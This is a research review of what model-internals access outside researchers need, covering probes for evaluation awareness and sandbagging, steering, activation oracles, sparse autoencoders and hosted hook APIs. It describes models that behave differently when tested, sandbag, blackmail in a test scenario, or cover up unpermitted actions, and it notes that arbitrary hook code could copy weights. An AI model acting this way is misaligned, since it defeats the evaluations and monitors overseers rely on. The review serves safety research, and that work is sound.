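Several recent studies probe for evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, safety results become unreliable. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) is a typical example. For each layer of 11 models, it computes a direction from 203 synthetic pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt has an answer that marks it as an evaluation, and the other has an answer that marks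 it as deployment. The paper then tests the direction on labelled prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark. The direction comes from the answer tokens, but the test score averages over the prompt tokens, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt looks like an evaluation.

These probes detect the signal in models of many sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on the same benchmark and found that the median best layer was 46% of the way up the stack. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal follows a power law in model size.

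Test prompts often look different from ordinary ones. If most evaluation examples were multiple-choice questions and most deployment examples were requests for help, a probe could separate the two by recognising the answer options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this objection to probe-based evidence in general. A LessWrong post, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, tries to remove the confound with a two-by-two dataset that controls for format. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a difference-of-means direction from this dataset still detected evaluation framing with an AUROC of about 0.81.

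The post also examined whether the direction explains sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. To identify the questions the model was failing on purpose, the author compared its scores with those it got under honest instructions, and injected noise into the model. The direction showed which prompts looked like tests, but not which answers the model was sabotaging. A monitor built on it would raise an alarm during every evaluation, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

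### Probes that failed on new data

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the clearest failure. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a trait they want to study. The study tested ten probes on four benchmarks to see whether they could predict when the model would emit a particular marker. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661, and its confidence interval included chance on two of the four benchmarks. Its true performance is probably somewhat lower, because it was the best of ten on those same benchmarks.

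Four of the ten probes were ready-made directions computed from contrasting examples, and these did not transfer. Their median scores lay between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four fell below chance on WildChat. But one scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so testing on BBH alone would have made it look excellent.

Token position also mattered, and probes worked best on activations from just before the model began its reasoning. Late in the reasoning, scores fell close to chance on WildChat and another benchmark, although on BBH one probe reached 0.86 a few tokens into the final answer. A service that saved activations only at the last token of the prompt would have let a user test just one of these positions.

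Kramár and colleagues found the same sensitivity to new data when they moved from short to long prompts. They solved that problem by changing how the probe combines tokens, but they don't claim to have solved it for jailbreaks or conversations. All of their probes and language models missed some of the published jailbreaks, so they describe the field as far from robust against deliberate attack.

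### What the studies needed besides activations

Kramár and colleagues trained their probe on ordinary prompts from real users so that it would learn what harmless requests look like, and Cunningham and colleagues used real traffic to measure how often their system would refuse paying customers. Outsiders can use public conversations, such as WildChat, as a partial substitute. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the two refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The WildChat refusal rate was thus 1.4 and 2.6 times the production rates. That is close enough for a research estimate, but a developer deciding whether to ship a safeguard needs the production rate.

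Both companies also needed a model that would answer harmful questions. To check that a rewritten attack still worked, Kramár and colleagues compared Gemini's reply with that of a "helpful-only" Gemini, a version without safety training that Google has not released. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Without such a model, a researcher can count the attacks that get past the probe but can't reliably tell which would have done harm.

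Other studies needed models trained for the purpose. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to write Python type hints (notes in the code about what sort of data each variable holds) when it was being evaluated and to leave them out otherwise. The first training stage used documents describing this behaviour. The type hints show the experimenter whether the model is acting as though it is being tested, and ordinary models have no such visible sign. Hooks can't create such a model, so the provider would have to offer fine-tuning and attach hooks to the fine-tuned version.

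A probe is also specific to one version of one model. When Cunningham and colleagues moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, their new system needed a probe that read the new model's activations. If a hosted service updated a model without changing its name, the update would invalidate users' probes without warning, and any dataset collected across the update would mix activations from two models.

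Large searches make stability more important. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, and their automated search tried about 2,500 designs. Typical error was 0.064 for the linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, while choosing the best starting point on validation data typically gained only 0.003. An activation API with limited computing time would therefore serve its users better by accepting new designs than by offering many repeats of a standard one.

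Some studies needed the text the model generated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score, from 0 to 3, how openly the outputs of six open-weight models expressed suspicion of a test. The probes in the model-organism study read activations in the middle of the model's reasoning. OpenAI returns its models' reasoning only in encrypted form, so an outsider with hooks on one of those models could read the activations at a reasoning token but wouldn't know which word the token stood for.

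### Testing causes, and the trouble with controls

Many of the evaluation-awareness studies went on to steer the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* steers towards and against its fitted direction. If that direction represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested, steering against it should make the model behave as it would in ordinary use.

Single-layer steering may be too weak for causal tests of evaluation awareness. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* added the evaluation-awareness direction at one layer in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, AUC never changed by more than 0.017, even though probes at those layers detected the signal clearly. The study therefore steered at several layers at once for its main causal tests. This fits Boxo and colleagues' finding, in a study of deception, that a model can spread one kind of information over dozens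 of directions.

Steering can also appear to work for the wrong reason. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's steering tests on GLM-5, an open-weight model of about 750 billion parameters, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, that vectors unrelated to testing changed the blackmail rate as much as the intended ones. One came from the difference between placing a book on the top shelf and on the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and the model often remarked that the situation was a test.

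Researchers can conclude little from the effect of an evaluation-awareness vector until they have compared it with the effects of many unrelated vectors. They could not make this comparison if a provider allowed steering only along a fixed list of approved directions, because it requires applying their own vectors at every layer.

The institute's researchers found that GLM-5 behaved differently when it suspected a test, and they found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. They did not find this in smaller models. Probes can separate test prompts from ordinary ones in models with only about a billion parameters, so the information appears at a much smaller scale than the behaviour does. A group that can only run small models can study how a model represents a test, but may never see the model behave differently because of it.

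### Which studies an outsider could have run

The table lists what each study used beyond reading activations, and whether hooks would have been enough if its model had been available only through an activation API with stable versions.

| Study | Needed besides reading activations | Could an outsider have run it through hooks? |
|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Text from the same models | Yes, read-only |
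| Chaudhary and colleagues | Models of many sizes | Yes, read-only |
| *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* | Access to every layer, in models of several sizes | Yes, read-only |
| *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* | Steering at several layers | Probes read-only; causal tests with steering |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | Steering; the model's full text | Yes, with steering |
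| *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* | Steering; noise injection | Yes, with steering, if the API can also inject the noise |
| Replication on GLM-5, as reported by Smith | Steering at all layers with the user's own vectors | Yes, with steering |
| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | A specially trained model | No, unless the provider hosts such a model |
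| *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* | A specially trained model; steering | No, unless the provider hosts such a model |
| Kramár and colleagues, on Gemini | User traffic; expert-labelled attacks; a helpful-only model | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Production traffic; fine-tuned classifiers; a model without safeguards; paid attackers | No |

Seven of the eleven studies would have been possible with hooks, though four of those would also have needed steering. All seven used downloadable open-weight models. Hooks would not have been enough for the other four. Two of these needed a specially trained model, which a provider could choose to host. The other two studied closed models, and an outsider would mostly have lacked the data and model variants.

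Outside researchers can still reproduce parts of the two closed-model studies. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison of probe designs on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B with public classification tasks, where an attention probe reached a median AUROC of 0.975. With read-only hooks, an outsider could run the same comparison on Gemini. Repeating the comparison on cyberattack prompts would be harder, because thousands of attack prompts would trigger the safeguards under study, and the outsider would probably need Google's permission first.

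## Which interpretability projects need which kind of access

Probes read activations without changing them, and many need only one layer. Other interpretability methods change activations, use attention patterns, backpropagate through the model or compare it with earlier versions. How much research an activation API could support depends on which of these operations researchers need.

In an online discussion in October 2025, AI safety researchers gave very different estimates of how much interpretability research hooks would support. One expected hooks to add a lot of complexity and perhaps serve only a small subset of the research, such as probe training. Another thought most interpretability work on frontier models would be possible if users could save residual-stream vectors and add their own, even at just one layer. One reason given for optimism was that researchers had moved away from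 complicated patching of attention heads and now worked almost entirely with the residual stream.

### Steering

In its simplest form, steering adds one fixed vector at one layer. The user sends the vector, the layer number and a prompt, and gets text back. The vector is often a difference of class means, which a server can compute.

Many published methods do more than this. A researcher may want to remove a direction r (scaled to length one) from the residual stream h:

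h ← h − (h · r) r.

Removing a direction r from a model's activations requires a hook that can read and write at the same point, because the amount to subtract depends on the activation. A token that measures 3 along r loses 3r, and one that measures 0.5 loses 0.5r. If the API could only add fixed vectors, subtracting 3r from both would leave the second token at −2.5. Removing the direction at one layer is often not enough, because any later layer can add it back. Blum and colleagues, who surveyed 20 interpretability methods, list the best-known method for suppressing a model's refusals as writing at every layer.

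Other methods steer only under certain conditions. In one that Blum and colleagues implemented, a hook at layer 12 compares the activation with a stored vector, and if the similarity passes a threshold, hooks at layers 15 to 23 add a refusal vector. The API therefore has to let hooks share a value within a single run. Without that feature, a user could imitate the method on a prompt with two calls, one to read layer 12 and one to steer. But the method decides whether to steer at each token, so generating an answer would take an extra call for every new token.

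A few methods write to places that hooks on the residual stream can't reach. One of the 20 adds its vectors inside the attention step. Two others switch experts on or off in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many alternative MLPs (the experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token. They do this by changing the router's scores. A hook on the stream can change the router's input, but it can't choose an expert.

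### Turning activations into text

A researcher can use a probe to answer only one question, chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. In the procedure Anthropic describes, the researcher saves activations from several layers of the target model, then writes the oracle a prompt that names the layer the activations came from, contains one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question in plain English. A hook adds each activation to the oracle's residual stream at layer 1, at the position of its placeholder.

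The oracle trains on yes/no versions of seven classification tasks and on questions about transcripts in which the target had special instructions, such as to act like a pirate. It also learns to predict the text before or after the token that an activation came from, which needs no labels. In one test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers gave the oracle the target's activations at the token that marks the assistant's turn and asked it for the word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks of this general kind. On the fourth, ordinary prompting could already get the target to reveal its secret.

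An oracle only needs to read the target's activations at a few layers. However, it usually starts as a copy of the target, so that a direction in one model's activations means nearly the same thing in the other's. An outsider who has only an API can't make that copy. A different model would have to learn to translate the target's activations, which may not have the same length as its own. The provider could train one oracle and host it, so that a user sends a prompt and a question and receives an answer.

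A hosted oracle would be hard for outside researchers to check. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that has detected several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself and report it as the target's. Researchers who could also train a linear probe on the same activations would have a partial check, because detecting "Irish" with the probe would show that the information is easy to read from the target's activations.

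Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation, and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards explanations that bring ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

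FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes the mean over many examples. Guessing the average every time gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The two models reached 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on text summaries, and the finished ones reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These tools also start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it reconstructs. Once built, they need one read at one middle-to-late layer, and testing an explanation requires a write at the same layer. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the residual stream. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common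 endings.

The explanations can contain false details. For example, an explanation of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so a hosted service would need to return explanations for several consecutive tokens, not just the one the user asked about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can study the method without a provider's help.

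### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE rewrites each activation x as a list of feature strengths f and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f(i),

so that x̂ stays close to x while few features are active at once. Nothing in this calculation involves the model's weights or gradients. The only input is activations from one layer, which makes SAE training one of the least demanding methods in the kind of access it needs, though it uses far more data than a typical probing study.

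Training an SAE on the server would avoid the 10 TB download for 500 million activations, but the trained SAE is also large. With a stream of 10,000 dimensions and a million features, W and D together contain 20 billion numbers, about two million times as many as a probe at the same layer, and take up 40 GB at two bytes each. A provider that trained SAEs for users would therefore probably keep them on the server and return which features were active on a text and which texts activated a given feature most.

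To test an SAE, researchers often replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ during a run and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. To test a feature, they add its direction to the residual stream and check whether the output changes in a way that matches the feature's label. Both tests require write access to activations at the layer where the SAE was trained.

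### Activation patching and its gradient shortcut

A researcher who uses activation patching to find where a model stores a fact patches one position at a time. A 20-token prompt in a 60-layer model has 1,200 residual-stream positions, so a full search takes 1,200 patched runs for each pair of prompts. A finer search patches the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. With 64 heads per layer, there are 76,800 head outputs to test across all token positions. Bucknall and Trager give path patching, which copies the activations of a single head, as an example of work that modifies activations.

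The user doesn't need to see the copied values, but the server has to store them between runs or accept both prompts in a single request. It also needs hooks at every layer, and at individual attention heads for the finer search.

Gradients make the search much cheaper. Let S be the score of interest, such as the logit of "TRUE" minus the logit of "FALSE". If h is the activation in the run being changed and h′ is its replacement, then

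change in S ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂S/∂h.

One backward pass gives the gradient ∂S/∂h at all 1,200 positions, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass replace 1,200 patched runs.

The formula assumes that S changes linearly, so it can miss large effects when S doesn't. Suppose S = σ(x), the sigmoid function, and patching moves x from 6 to −6. The true change is −0.995, but the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the formula predicts a change of −0.03. Researchers can confirm the largest predicted effects with real patching, but they will still miss large effects that the formula predicted to be small.

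An API that let researchers change activations but not compute gradients could still support patching studies, though a broad search would take several hundred times as much computation as it would with gradients. Supporting gradients would also be a bigger change for the provider than adding another hook, because ordinary serving software only runs the model forwards, and a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the whole forward run.

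Some tools use gradients only while researchers are building them. One example is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at a middle layer. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes, and researchers make the lens by averaging Jacobians over many token positions. The gradients at some positions are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens mainly by sorting the activations at each layer into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learning how much weight to give each Jacobian. In practice, the weights mostly discarded the clusters that gave poor readouts.

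The improved lens is still one matrix per layer, so if a provider fitted it once, anyone with read access could apply it. But the improvement came from changing how the gradients were averaged, which someone with only the fitted matrices could not have done.

### Attention patterns

The attention pattern of one head is

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

with one row for each token. Q and K come from multiplying the residual stream by two of the head's weight matrices, and d is the length of their rows. Someone who has the stream but not those matrices can't calculate A. Attention patterns therefore need either a hook of their own or a server that does the multiplication.

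Attention patterns also grow much faster than the stream as texts get longer. The earlier example model, with 80 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers, produces 320 million stream values for a 1,000-token prompt. If each layer has 64 heads, the same prompt produces about 2.6 billion attention scores, eight times as many. At 10,000 tokens, there are 80 times as many scores as stream values.

Four of the 20 methods in the survey by Blum and colleagues use attention scores. Three detect hallucinations, and the fourth detects jailbreaks by looking at the last token of the prompt. Blum and colleagues note that such methods rarely use the whole grid of scores and usually need only those above a threshold or at particular positions. A server could return those scores without producing an enormous file. But production software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the scores, so an ordinary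 hook can't read them.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs need most kinds of access at once. They aim to trace the steps by which a model arrived at a particular token, as a network of features that influence one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the name of an invented organisation and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word fed features for producing its first letter in the right place, and these fed a feature for producing "DAG".

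To draw such a graph, researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Its features at layer l read the residual stream x(l) there:

f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l)).

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The transcoder then predicts the output of the MLP in each layer from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

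m̂(l) = Σ D(k→l) f(k), summing over layers k = 1, …, l.

Training a cross-layer transcoder requires two vectors per layer for every token, the residual stream that the features read and the MLP output they have to predict. In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers, that is 2.4 MB per token, compared with 20 KB for an SAE at one layer. Storing these vectors for 500 million tokens would take 1.2 petabytes, compared with 10 TB for the SAE. Each feature also writes to its own layer and all later ones, so a transcoder with ten million features spread evenly over 60 layers would need about three trillion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues say that simpler transcoders, which each predict only one layer's MLP output, also give useful attribution graphs.

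Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, put in place of the MLPs, led to the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases. For a particular prompt, the researchers make up the difference. They add the transcoder's errors back in, and they freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values the original model gave them. The result reproduces the original output exactly, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The strength of a link from feature s to feature t is

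A(s→t) = f(s) × w(s→t),

where w(s→t) measures how much the input to t would change if s were slightly more active. The researchers compute w with a backward pass through the original model, in which they treat the MLP outputs, attention patterns and scaling factors as constants.

An exact match on one prompt doesn't prove that the replacement model works the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and check whether the later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it.

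To build an attribution graph, an outside group would need reads at every layer, MLP outputs, attention patterns, gradients and writes. The finished graph is much smaller. After the researchers remove the weakest links, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which would fit in about a megabyte. A provider that had trained a replacement model for its own use could therefore let outsiders request graphs for their prompts without transferring much data. But outsiders could not improve the replacement model, and they would have to rely on the provider's measurements of how well it matched the original.

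### Analysis of the weights

Some researchers study the network's own parts without training a second model. An MLP neuron reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. If neuron i in an early layer writes along o(i) and neuron j in a later layer reads along r(j), the strength of their direct connection is roughly o(i) · r(j). Computing this requires the weights but no prompt.

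In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that studying individual neurons deserves much more attention. Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata thinks most of these apparent mixtures arise because a neuron comes to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the essay a solid contribution but points out that the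 two percentages are not directly comparable.

An activation API would cover part of this programme. With a hook inside the MLP, researchers could find the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, the usual way to learn what it detects. Hooks on the residual stream alone would not be enough, because the neuron's activation also depends on its input weights. Tracing how neurons connect requires the weights themselves, or a server that computes the products o(i) · r(j). Tracking how a neuron develops from detecting "iy" to detecting "do it yourself" also requires saved versions of the model from different points in training. Cammarata has these for models trained for the purpose, but only the developer has them for a commercial model.

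Ameisen and colleagues work out how the model adds small numbers by analysing the weights of their transcoder instead of the model's own. In general, though, they find these weights harder to interpret than a graph for a single prompt, because many connections between features are interference that doesn't matter in practice.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Comparing one with the finished model, or a fine-tuned model with its original, can show what a stage of training changed. The simplest comparison runs the same text through both and subtracts one activation from the other:

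Δh = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

Anthropic's oracles can interpret this difference, Δh, directly. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrow dataset that made it misbehave more widely, and the oracle had to identify the subject of that data from Δh. The oracle was not trained on activations from the fine-tuned model.

Comparing versions of a model requires the same hooks as a probe, but the provider must be willing to host each version. A provider that offers fine-tuning could fairly easily attach hooks to both the user's version and the original. Providers have more reason to withhold checkpoints of a commercial model, since some may lack the safety training of the released version.

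Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations from their autoencoder and found that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led them to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. An outsider with activation hooks on the checkpoint could have suspected the training data, but would have needed access to that data to confirm the cause.

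thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreement to give outside assessors model checkpoints, training data and other internal resources. Goodfire's researchers will work inside the company, rather than through an API, and analyse model internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "yes" means the method always needs the access, and "some" means only certain versions do. "Setup" means someone needs the access once, to build a tool that others can then use without it. Access counts even when the server does the work and the user never sees the values. The weights column covers copies of the model as well as direct analysis of its parameters.

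| Method | One-layer read | Many-layer read | Write | Attention patterns | Gradients | Weights | Checkpoints or variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Yes | Some | Some | No | No | No | No |
| Steering | Setup | Some | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SAE training | Yes | No | Some | No | No | No | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No | No | No |
| Activation oracles | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Setup | Some |
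| Natural language autoencoders | Yes | No | Some | No | No | Setup | Some |
| Jacobian lens | Yes | Some | No | No | Setup | No | No |
| Attention analysis | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradient-based attribution | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attribution graphs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weight analysis | Some | Some | No | No | No | Yes | Some |
| Comparison of versions | Yes | Some | Some | No | No | No | Yes |

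Hooks that read and write the residual stream would support the first four methods, except for the versions of patching that work on attention. They would also support the next three if the provider built and hosted the tools. The last five need more than these hooks, but three of them would become possible if the API also computed gradients and gave access to attention patterns and MLP outputs: attention analysis, gradient-based attribution and attribution graphs.

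### Testing the two estimates against published work

Researchers use some of these methods more often than others, so counting rows is a poor way to estimate the share of research that hooks would cover. Two surveys of published papers help, although they were designed for other purposes.

Bucknall and Trager classified 66 papers on AI safety by how the researchers had accessed their models. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 used models that the researchers or their organisation had built, 9 used open-source models and 2 combined several kinds of access. None relied on an API alone, whereas 5 of the 15 papers on evaluating models did.

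No major provider sold access to internals at the time, so the zero is weaker support for the pessimistic estimate than it seems. It shows that interpretability researchers couldn't work with text and log-probabilities alone, which an activation API would be meant to fix. The sample also leans towards company research, because it began with papers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and then added papers that cited them. It ends in April 2023, before researchers had developed activation oracles, natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens or attribution graphs.

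The same survey's record of which internals each paper used is better evidence. Interpretability papers inspected and modified activations only slightly more often than other internals, such as weights and gradients. If that is still true, hooks limited to activations would not be enough for many projects.

The survey by Blum and colleagues suggests the opposite. They sorted their 20 methods into ten groups and picked one representative from each. Seven of the ten act after the MLP block, where the residual stream is easy to reach, and one of those seven also acts after the attention step. Only three of the ten work at a single layer.

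Counting all 20 methods by the group Blum and colleagues assigned them to gives a rough test of the optimistic estimate:

| What the API allows | Methods it would cover |
|---|---|
| Reading or adding to the stream at one layer | 5 of 20 |
| Reading or writing the stream at any layer, with conditions | 13 of 20 |
| The above, plus attention scores | 17 of 20 |
| The above, plus writes inside the attention step and to the router | 20 of 20 |

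Some of the methods that write at many layers might work tolerably well at one, so five is probably too low. But the optimistic estimate looks much more plausible if users can choose any layer, or several at once. Support for conditional writes also matters, because 5 of the 13 methods that write do so only when a test is met.

Even 13 of 20 probably overstates the share for interpretability research as a whole. Blum and colleagues wanted to know what their software would have to support while a model answers users, so they chose methods that run then. That ruled out weight analysis, which needs no prompt, and attribution graphs, which need a backward pass that ordinary serving never performs. The survey also describes each method in its finished form, so a steering method counts as a write even though its developers first had to find a vector and try it at different layers.

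The evidence suggests that hooks on the residual stream at all layers would support most methods for monitoring or steering a running model, but a smaller share of the research that explains how the model produces its answers. Neither survey measures the share of explanatory research directly, and the 2023 figures are too old to establish it.

### Where the field is moving

The largest interpretability teams have shifted towards the work that hooks support best. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had turned over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems and measuring progress on them.

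A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main project had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors have to rely more on activations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

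Such monitors mostly need read access. A probe on a few layers or an oracle hosted by the provider would fit an activation API well, and outside researchers could use the API to test whether a developer's monitors catch what they should. Research on decomposing models into components, which needs gradients and replacement models, is now a smaller part of Anthropic's plans. Cammarata's essay instead focuses on neurons and weights, and if other groups confirm its findings, demand for access that hooks can't provide may grow again.

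Anthropic's other main reason for the change fits an API less well. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and that interpretability researchers increasingly investigate why. An outsider could run a published transcript of such an incident through the model, using hooks to read what it represented at each step and steer it to find out which factors mattered. But tracing the behaviour to its origin in training, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the Russian replies, would also require checkpoints and training data.

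## Ways to let outside researchers run hooks on a hosted model

A provider that offers hooks has to decide who writes the code that runs alongside the weights. It can run whatever code a researcher sends, accept only experiments made up of approved operations, offer a short menu of ready-made hooks, or give researchers a catalogue of named concepts instead of the activations. Companies and research groups have built systems of all four kinds.

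One small experiment is enough to compare them. A researcher has a probe with direction w, which detects whether a model represents a statement as true, and a vector v that seems to push the model towards calling statements true. For each prompt, the researcher wants to read the residual stream h after layer 40 and calculate the probe's score at the last token,

s = w · h,

then add 4v to the stream at every token, let the model finish, and see how far it now favours "TRUE" over "FALSE":

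D = logit(TRUE) − logit(FALSE).

Each prompt gives two numbers, s and D.

### Arbitrary code: Garçon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Garçon, an internal tool that Anthropic built so that its interpretability researchers could work on models too large for one machine. A researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model, then connects to it from a notebook. The model has named "probe points", each of which marks an array of numbers that the researcher can read or change. Garçon also uses the word "probes" for the functions that researchers attach to these points, but these are hooks, not trained classifiers.

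Besides the array, each function receives a save context, an object in which it can store data. If the function returns nothing, the model carries on with the original array. The experiment takes a few lines (the names of the points vary between models):

```
def hook(save, h):                 # h: one row per token
    save.s = h[0, -1] @ w          # probe score at the last token
    return h + 4 * v               # steer every token

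point  = rmodel.probe_points["layers.40.output"]
logits = rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(hook)])
D      = logits[0, -1, TRUE] - logits[0, -1, FALSE]
```

A Python library called cloudpickle turns the hook function into bytes, and the server unpacks and runs it. The function can be any Python code, so it can reduce the data before anything leaves the server. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the texts that activate each neuron most strongly. Their hook keeps a running top ten for each neuron as millions of examples pass through the model. Returning the full activations for every example would be orders of magnitude slower.

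A researcher could use the save context in the same way to keep the class sums for a difference-of-means probe, or the second-moment matrix for least squares. Garçon also computes gradients of any loss the researcher supplies, and its `get_parameter` call returns the weights of any part of the model. It can therefore support nearly every method that works on a single model, including weight analysis.

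An outside provider could not check such code reliably, because no automatic check can establish in general what an arbitrary program will do. A function with the same inputs and outputs as the one above could open the files that hold the weights, copy another user's prompts from memory, or start a program that keeps running after the experiment ends. Anthropic didn't need such a check because its users were staff who could already download the weights from storage.

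Accounts differ on whether Garçon's users can share a model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, write that running arbitrary code makes sharing unsafe, so each user has to start a separate copy. Elhage and colleagues write that several users may share a server, because the server keeps a separate save context for each connection. Both accounts can be right, since separate contexts stop colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's results but don't stop a user from deliberately reading them.

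Researchers who don't know each other would need separate copies of the model, which are expensive. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that running a model with 530 billion parameters takes one terabyte of memory, or at least 13 GPUs (the processors that run these models) with 80 GB each. Ten researchers would occupy at least 130 GPUs, most of them idle while the researchers read their results.

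### A graph of operations: NNsight and NDIF

To let many researchers share one copy of a model, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote NNsight, a Python library for describing experiments, and built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs those experiments on large open-weight models. The US National Science Foundation has funded NDIF. Researchers send the service a description of the calculation instead of a program.

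The description takes the form of a computation graph, a diagram in which values feed into operations and operations produce new values. The model's own forward pass is one such graph, with values V and operations A. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph, with values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of link join them:

- A getter carries a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, so it belongs to V × A′.
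- A setter carries a value from the experiment to an operation in the model, so it belongs to V′ × A.

The researcher's experiment becomes:

```
getter:   output of layer 40  →  h
          s  = w · h[last token]              save
          h′ = h + 4v
setter:   h′  →  input of layer 41
getter:   final logits  →  z
          D  = z[TRUE] − z[FALSE]             save
```

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues add a rule against cycles. Within an intervention, the value a getter reads can't depend on the operation that receives a setter's value. For example, a researcher can't read layer 40 and use the result to change layer 30 in the same run. Layer 40 depends on layer 30, which would then depend on layer 40, so the server couldn't calculate either one first. The researcher could still save layer 40 in one run and use the saved value at layer 30 in another.

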